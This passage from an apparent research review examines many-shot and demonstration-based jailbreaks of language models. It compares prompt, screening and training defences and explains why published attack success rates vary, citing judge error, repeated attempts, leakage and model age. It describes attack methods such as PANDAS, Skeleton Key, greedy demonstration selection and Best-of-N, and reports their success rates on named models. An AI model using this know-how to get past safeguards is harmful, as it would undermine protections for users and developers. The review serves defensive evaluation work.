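Tests on Skeleton Key, a published jailbreak that doesn't use selected demonstrations, give better evidence for matching. The attack succeeded 53.4% of the time without a defence and 42.5% when the defence used refusals of a different attack. Retrieval from a pool that included 100 refusals of Skeleton Key lowered the rate to 20.4%.

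Retrieval also uses much more memory and time than a fixed refusal. The embedding model needs 29 gigabytes of graphics memory, which raises the total from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes with four examples. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, running time rose 66%, from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. Retrieval itself took 13.3 seconds, and most of the remaining increase came from processing longer prompts.

Average scores on ordinary tasks changed little, staying at 63.3% on MMLU and falling from 70.3% to 69.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Coding scores changed more, falling from 61.6% to 57.3% on Llama and rising from 67.1% to 78.7% on Qwen.

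### Combining examples with written instructions

Written warnings may be more effective than example refusals against long attacks. In the 205-shot test on Claude 2.0, the In-Context Defense lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%. Anil and colleagues also tested the Cautionary Warning Defense, which adds a warning about jailbreaks before and after the user's prompt, and it lowered the rate to 2%. The results were similar with shorter attacks.

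The warning after the prompt may account for much of this, since SafeEnd also adds its text there. Anil and colleagues used harmful demonstrations in random order, without optimising them or adapting them to the warning. They say the effect on ordinary use still needs testing.

Instructions and examples don't always reinforce each other when a developer combines them. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, from February 2026, compares a role-based prompt, which tells the model that it is a safe assistant, with a task-based prompt, which tells it that its task is to respond safely. Both worked well without examples. On Qwen3-8B, the share of safe responses to jailbreaks rose from 75.6% to 98.8% with the role-based prompt and to 93.1% with the task-based one.

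The study then added three examples, either ordinary questions with helpful answers or harmful requests with refusals. The table shows how the share of safe responses changed on AdvBench, in percentage points:

| Model | Role + ordinary | Role + refusals | Task + ordinary | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
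| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |

Adding examples strengthened role-based prompts by up to 4.5 points but weakened task-based prompts by up to 21.2 points. The proposed explanation is that examples of a well-behaved assistant reinforce the role, while any extra text draws the model's attention away from a task instruction.

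Ordinary examples harm task-based prompts more clearly than they help role-based ones. Across all five models, they changed the results of role-based prompts by an average of +0.1 points and refusals by −0.9. The paper reports averages of about +2 for role-based prompts, but these exclude the reasoning mode, which did worse with examples in every case. Across the paper's four benchmarks, the average change was slightly negative for role-based prompts (−0.6 and −0.9) and more negative for task-based ones (−3.0 and −4.0).

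This study used six fixed jailbreak templates that contained no harmful demonstrations, random or selected, and the attacker didn't adapt them to the defence. The results may not carry over to many-shot prompts. But they suggest that adding refusals to a safety prompt that already works can make it less effective, so a developer should test the combination.

### Screening requests before the model answers

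If added examples can hurt, it makes sense to use them only for suspicious prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of adding eight benign examples to every prompt. In their theory, such examples are evidence for the model's safe mode. The average benchmark score of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B fell from 79.1 to 76.8, and its score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, fell from 79.0 to 75.6. With five examples, the average was 77.6.

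Their alternative, risk-gated injection, starts with a small detector that is separate from the main model. It gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to cause harmful behaviour. Two thresholds determine what happens next:

- Below the lower threshold, the prompt goes to the model unchanged.
- Between the thresholds, the system adds five benign examples just before the final request.
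- Above the upper threshold, the system may refuse directly.

The team trained the detector on 520 harmful inputs written by GPT-5 and 520 ordinary questions about images. They then froze the detector and the main model and learned the thresholds by minimising

loss = L_utility + μ · L_robustness.

The first term is large when the defended model answers ordinary questions badly, and the second when it fails to respond safely to harmful ones. A higher μ therefore favours safety over usefulness. The team chose μ = 0.7 because raising it to 1.0 lowered the success rate of text attacks only from 24.4% to 22.1%, while also lowering the average benchmark score from 71.5 to 70.1.

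These are the results for text attacks with eight harmful demonstrations on Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Defence | Success rate | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 72.1 |
| In-Context Defense | 41.0% | 71.6 |
| Always inject benign examples | 36.5% | 70.3 |
| Risk-gated injection | 24.4% | 71.5 |

Most of the protection comes from the added examples. The attack success rate was 30.1% when the system only added examples and 45.1% when it only refused prompts directly. With both, the system added examples to 77.8% of harmful text prompts, refused 21.5% and let 0.7% through unchanged.

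Selective injection protected better than injection into every prompt, which is surprising because the gate can only reduce how often the examples appear. The always-on version used benign responses paired with adversarially altered images, so a difference in the examples may explain the result, and the comparison doesn't show that gating itself improves safety. Gating does benefit ordinary use, since most harmless prompts should reach the model without extra text. On Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the gated version kept the average score at 78.9.

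The defence added 0.18 seconds (13%) to an average response time of 1.34 seconds on Qwen3-VL-8B. It added 9% to 18% on the other models. With a single cut-off at 0.5, the detector missed 3.3% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless ones. Its harmless training examples were ordinary picture questions, so it might make more mistakes on legitimate questions about dangerous subjects.

Zhang and colleagues optimised the text of their harmful demonstrations but didn't search for the best ones to include. When they tested an attacker who knew about the detector, the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 24.4% to as much as 45.2%, which left only about a quarter of the original reduction. A more robust detector brought the rate down to 39.2%. Theirs is the only one of the four defences that its own developers tested against demonstrations adapted to it, and the result is a good reason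 not to treat the others' low success rates as worst-case estimates.

### Training against the attack

Prompt defences don't remove the model's tendency to learn from harmful demonstrations. Training could in principle remove it, but Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised only the starting level, C, in their power law. It didn't reduce α, the rate at which extra demonstrations help the attack.

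They therefore tried training on the attack itself. One dataset paired many-shot attacks of up to ten demonstrations with harmless responses, and also included harmless many-shot prompts with harmless answers. After supervised fine-tuning on this data, the model was less likely to respond harmfully to a request without demonstrations. But in tests with up to 30 demonstrations, each extra one still helped the attack about as much as it had before fine-tuning.

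Reinforcement learning had the same result. The team took a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to ten demonstrations. A preference model penalised harmful answers. C rose again and α stayed about the same, even when attacks made up as much as half of the training prompts.

In the earlier example, with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the attack needed 256 demonstrations to reach a probability of 61%. To reach the same probability, it would need 1,024 if training doubled C to 16, or 65,536 if training instead halved α to 0.25.

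Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a higher C may be enough to protect a model with a short context window. Limiting the window would also limit the attack, but it would make the model less useful. Anil and colleagues used random demonstrations in their training experiments, so the margin of protection could be smaller against selected ones. With Ma and colleagues' topic search, the attack worked about as well on a different model with a quarter of the demonstrations, a reduction large enough to cancel the doubling of C in the example.

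*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) later tested fine-tuning and input sanitisation, which cleans up the user's text before the model reads it, both separately and together. Each defence alone made the attack somewhat less effective.

MTSA and MUSE, the training methods in Chen and colleagues' comparison, more than halved the success of both plain demonstrations and PANDAS. But both were much less effective than SafeEnd and did more harm to ordinary use. MTSA took 5.5 hours of training and lowered Llama's average benchmark score from 33.9 to 31.3. MUSE took 4.2 hours, lowered the score to 32.1, and raised Llama's refusal rate on the harmless XSTest prompts from 9% to 28%. As with SafeEnd, the attacker didn't adapt to either method.

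Developers' own defences are harder to assess from outside. In April 2024, Anil and colleagues announced that Anthropic had briefed other AI developers about many-shot jailbreaking and added mitigations to its own systems. In He and Li's later tests, the plain attack still worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max result suggests that a developer can stop the plain attack, but doesn't show whether training, screening or added text is responsible.

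## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

Three teams have run the same two attacks on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, using requests from AdvBench. One attack uses plain demonstrations. The other is PANDAS, in which Ma and colleagues optimise the mix of topics and change the wording. The success rates range from 4% to 50%:

| Tested by | Demonstrations | Judge | Plain | PANDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
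| Ma and colleagues | 128 | Harm classifier | 11% | 16% |
| Chen and colleagues | 32 | LlamaGuard-3 | 43.5% | 50% |
| He and Li | 256 | GPT-4 | 14% | 8% |
| He and Li | 256 | Llama Guard | 10% | 4% |

PANDAS beat plain demonstrations in two of the three tests and did worse in the third. Prompt length doesn't explain the differences in success rates, since the highest rates come with the fewest demonstrations. Even that is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues' paper gives conflicting numbers of demonstrations. The teams also wrote different demonstrations, used different judges and may have allowed different numbers of attempts.

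### Success per attempt and per request

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. Reflection, an AI developer, commissioned the security firm Gray Swan to attack its open-weight model Beam with an automated attacker, which had up to 200 attempts at each harmful scenario. The report gives both the attack success rate, which is the share of individual attempts that produced a harmful response, and the break rate, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did.

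On biological and chemical weapons, attempts rarely succeeded and the attacker broke fewer than half of the scenarios. On cyberattacks, influence operations and general harmful content, attempts also rarely succeeded, but the attacker eventually broke most of the scenarios. Someone who automates the search will therefore probably succeed on these three topics, even though a single attempt will probably fail.

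If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 2%, 50 attempts succeed at least once 64% of the time, and 200 attempts 98% of the time.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, mainly because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose a model answers one of ten requests 20% of the time and never answers the other nine. The average success rate is still 2%, but 50 attempts per request will succeed on only 10% of the requests, not the 64% expected if attempts were independent. Attempts can also affect one another. An attacker that learns from refusals may improve as it goes, while near-copies of a failed prompt tend to fail too.

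In Hua and Wei's results, 13.8% of Llama-2's responses were harmful when the prompt included eight greedily chosen demonstrations. If every response had been independent and equally likely to be harmful, about 91% of requests would have produced at least one harmful response in 16, but 62% did. A formula that makes these assumptions is therefore an unreliable way to convert one measure into the other.

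Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found published comparisons between success rates over many tries and success rates over one. In one comparison, Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own attack on Llama-2-13B-Chat and 31% for Zou and colleagues' token-level attack. Huang's attack had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, while Zou's had one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per response would produce a success 98% of the time.

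The same team then asked Llama-2-7B-Chat 160 supposedly harmful requests with no jailbreak. They sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, although with a different judge. Many of the requests were mild, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so 83% exaggerates how unsafe the model is. The result still shows that an attack measured over many tries should be compared with a baseline that gets as many tries.

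Selection studies vary in the same way. When testing their topic search, Ma and colleagues count a request as a success if any of three attempts works, while Hua and Wei report both measures over 16 responses.

### Search budgets and sample sizes

The number of final attempts doesn't include the work of finding the prompt. Greedy search and random substitution score hundreds of contexts or more per request, and the topic search needs full responses to long prompts. Two methods with the same success rate can therefore require very different amounts of access and money.

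*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models differed more than a hundredfold. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one with a success rate above 75% in at least one area of misuse. On the two weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, searches guided by experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random searches did. A model's apparent safety therefore depends on the skill of the search as well as its budget.

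Success rates also depend on the form of the attack. In tests by Cisco, the success rate on GPT-5.4 was 2.74% for single messages and 24.68% for conversations. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 2.19% and 11.16%. Comparisons of demonstration attacks need to use the same number of shots, and preferably the same number of tokens, since Kim and colleagues found that length alone can weaken a model's safeguards.

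Many of the differences between selection methods were also measured on only 50 requests. With that sample size, a measured success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 64%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier warnings that small evaluations make comparisons unreliable. Testing both methods on the same requests helps because neither gets an easier set, but it doesn't make 50 requests representative of all harmful requests.

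### Near-copies in the pool

A selector can also succeed by finding the answer to the test request in its demonstration pool. Suppose the request is to explain procedure X, and the pool contains a differently worded request for X with a full answer. If the selector picks this demonstration, the target model may produce a harmful response just by copying the answer. This leakage makes the selector look better at weakening refusals than it is.

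Hua and Wei had to guard against overlap between demonstrations and test requests because they built their pool from all of AdvBench and took 50 of their test requests from the same list. They turned each request into a vector and excluded any demonstration whose request had a cosine similarity above 0.6 to the test request, on a scale where identical texts score 1. This removes obvious copies, but it compares only the requests, so a demonstration with a different request but a useful answer can get through.

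Another 50 test requests came from HarmBench, which is a better check because the pool wasn't drawn from it. The headline success rate for the Llama models was about 90% on both benchmarks, so copying from AdvBench is probably not the main explanation. The two benchmarks may still contain similar requests, so removing the target's whole category of harm from the pool is a stricter test. Anil and colleagues' varied prompts still worked in that test.

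Leakage can also happen during tuning, and Ma and colleagues may have tuned their topic mix on the requests they tested it on.

### How often are the judges wrong?

Researchers can't read every response, so they mostly rely on automated judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked several against human labels on 596 responses. HarmBench's classifier had a precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) of 0.835 and a recall (the share of harmful responses that are flagged) of 0.974. Three general chat models acting as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

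At those rates, if a set of responses contained 100 harmful ones, the classifier would label about 117 responses as successes, 97 of them correctly. The worst chat model would identify only six of the 100.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results. Its 6,642 human labels cover responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless responses, four judges, including HarmBench's classifier and LlamaGuard-3, were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

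People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged. This excludes most plain refusals, which are the easiest cases, so the result doesn't mean that judges are wrong about half of all responses. Reflection tested a judge that decides whether a model refused, using 600 responses across its harm categories. The judge matched the majority of three human labels 91.5% of the time. The two results are compatible if judges classify clear refusals accurately and often misjudge responses that look compliant but aren't harmful.

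Such false positives add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will record at least one success in 50 attempts for about 40% of the requests that the model never answered harmfully. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but multiplying each attack's rate by the judge's precision moved it to the lowest. Collecting several flagged responses per request gave more reliable results than stopping at the first.

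None of those five attacks uses demonstrations, so the error could be larger or smaller for the attacks in selection studies. The direction of the error also varies. Hua and Wei often saw models refuse and then provide harmful content anyway, and a judge that searches for refusal phrases would count those responses as failed attacks.

#### When judge error distorts a comparison

A bad judge doesn't necessarily invalidate a comparison between random and selected demonstrations. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

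TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful responses the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless ones it flags. If both error rates are the same for the two methods, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, a true gain of 20 percentage points would look like 12. The judge would understate the benefit of selection but wouldn't create one from nothing.

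It is a bigger problem if the judge's error rates differ between systems. In an example from the same paper, two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The judge flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless responses from the first system, but 76% and 16% from the second. Selected demonstrations could cause a similar distortion by changing the style or length of the target model's answers.

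In He and Li's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AdvBench, the choice of judge changed which attack had the higher success rate. PANDAS scored 68% and plain demonstrations 64% when GPT-4 was the judge, but PANDAS scored 54% and plain demonstrations 68% when Llama Guard was.

#### Selecting with the judge that grades the result

Reported success rates are more likely to be inflated when the same judge guides the search and scores the outcome. A search that tries many contexts will keep some because the judge overrates the responses they produce, and scoring those contexts with the same judge repeats the error. Ma and colleagues' topic search is exposed to this risk, but the searches that optimise a compliant opening are not.

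A judge can also influence the demonstrations before any search begins. Chen and colleagues checked that LlamaGuard-3 classified the request and answer in every demonstration as unsafe, and then used LlamaGuard-3 as their main judge. A target model that imitates those answers will tend to produce text that LlamaGuard-3 flags, even if the content is useless. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that automated classifiers can flag harmless answers and miss harmful ones, and they recommend more human evaluation.

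### How old are the tested models?

Most of the evidence on selection comes from small open models that are at least two years old:

| Study | Main targets | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OpenChat-3.5, Starling-LM-7B, Qwen1.5-7B, GPT-4 | 2023–2024 |
| Hua and Wei | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Starling-LM-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, OpenChat-3.6-8B | 2023–2024 |
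| Ma and colleagues | Five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, OpenChat-3.6-8B and GLM-4-9B | 2024 |

Nobody seems to have published a test of random substitution or greedy search on a leading model from 2026. PANDAS is the only one of these attacks with results on fairly recent leading models. These are He and Li's success rates with 256 demonstrations, averaged over 50 AdvBench and 80 HarmBench requests:

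| Target | Plain | PANDAS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 35.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.5% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% | 4.5% |

PANDAS was no better than plain demonstrations overall, and was about ten points worse on the two models where the attacks worked. Chen and colleagues likewise found that PANDAS added at most 0.5 points on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite its large lead on AdvBench requests against Llama-3.1-8B.

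This weakens the case for topic selection on current models but doesn't settle it. The changes to the wording may have made the attack less effective. He and Li also used its default settings, and if those include a topic mix tuned on an older model, their test partly measures how well that mix transfers to newer ones. The zeros don't prove immunity either, since an attack with a true success rate of 2% would still fail on all 130 requests about 7% of the time.

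Newer models aren't reliably safer against short demonstrations. Adversa AI, a security company, reports that an attack disguised as a few-shot pattern task succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-5.4 and never on the older GPT-5.

Independent evaluations cover newer models but mostly report on jailbreaks in general. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, its estimates for chemical weapons were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low, but the Beam results show that a model with a low rate per attempt can still be far from safe against a persistent attacker.

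Developers also classify jailbreaks in broad groups. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections for jailbreaks and multi-turn jailbreaks. A many-shot prompt is hard to place in either group because it imitates a long conversation but can be sent in a single message.

Reported success rates also depend on whether a test covers only the model or the whole service. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. A closed model may therefore do better because a separate filter blocks the prompt. The filter does protect users of the service, but the better score is little evidence of whether the model itself would follow the demonstrations.

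### Isolating the effect of selection

A convincing test would keep the pool, formatting, requests, number of shots and number of final attempts the same, and change only how the experimenter fills the prompt. Four conditions would separate the main effects. The success rates here are invented:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One random set | 30% |
| Best of 1,000 random sets, according to the proxy | 40% |
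| Set found by a search that scores 1,000 contexts, then shuffled | 44% |
| The same set in the order the search chose | 50% |

In this example, the search raises the success rate by 20 percentage points over a random draw, with 14 points from choosing the demonstrations and six from ordering them. Scoring many random sets is enough to get half of the total gain. The first condition should use several draws, and the experimenter should report the spread as well as the average.

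Two further conditions would help explain any gain. One would pair each request with demonstrations selected for a different request, to show whether demonstrations need to match the request or work well in general. The other would sample the target model the same number of times without demonstrations, to show how much repeated attempts achieve alone.

The final test should use requests and a judge that were not used for tuning. People should also label a random sample of responses from every condition, including ones the judge marked harmless, to check whether the judge's error rate differs between conditions. If success rates are near 50%, an experiment needs roughly 400 requests per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points, or fewer if both methods use the same requests.

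Gemma-4-31B is one suitable target. It is a recent open model, so an experimenter can read its output probabilities. Dai and Patel found that harmful demonstrations made it more compliant but did not make it comply every time, so selection could still raise the success rate.
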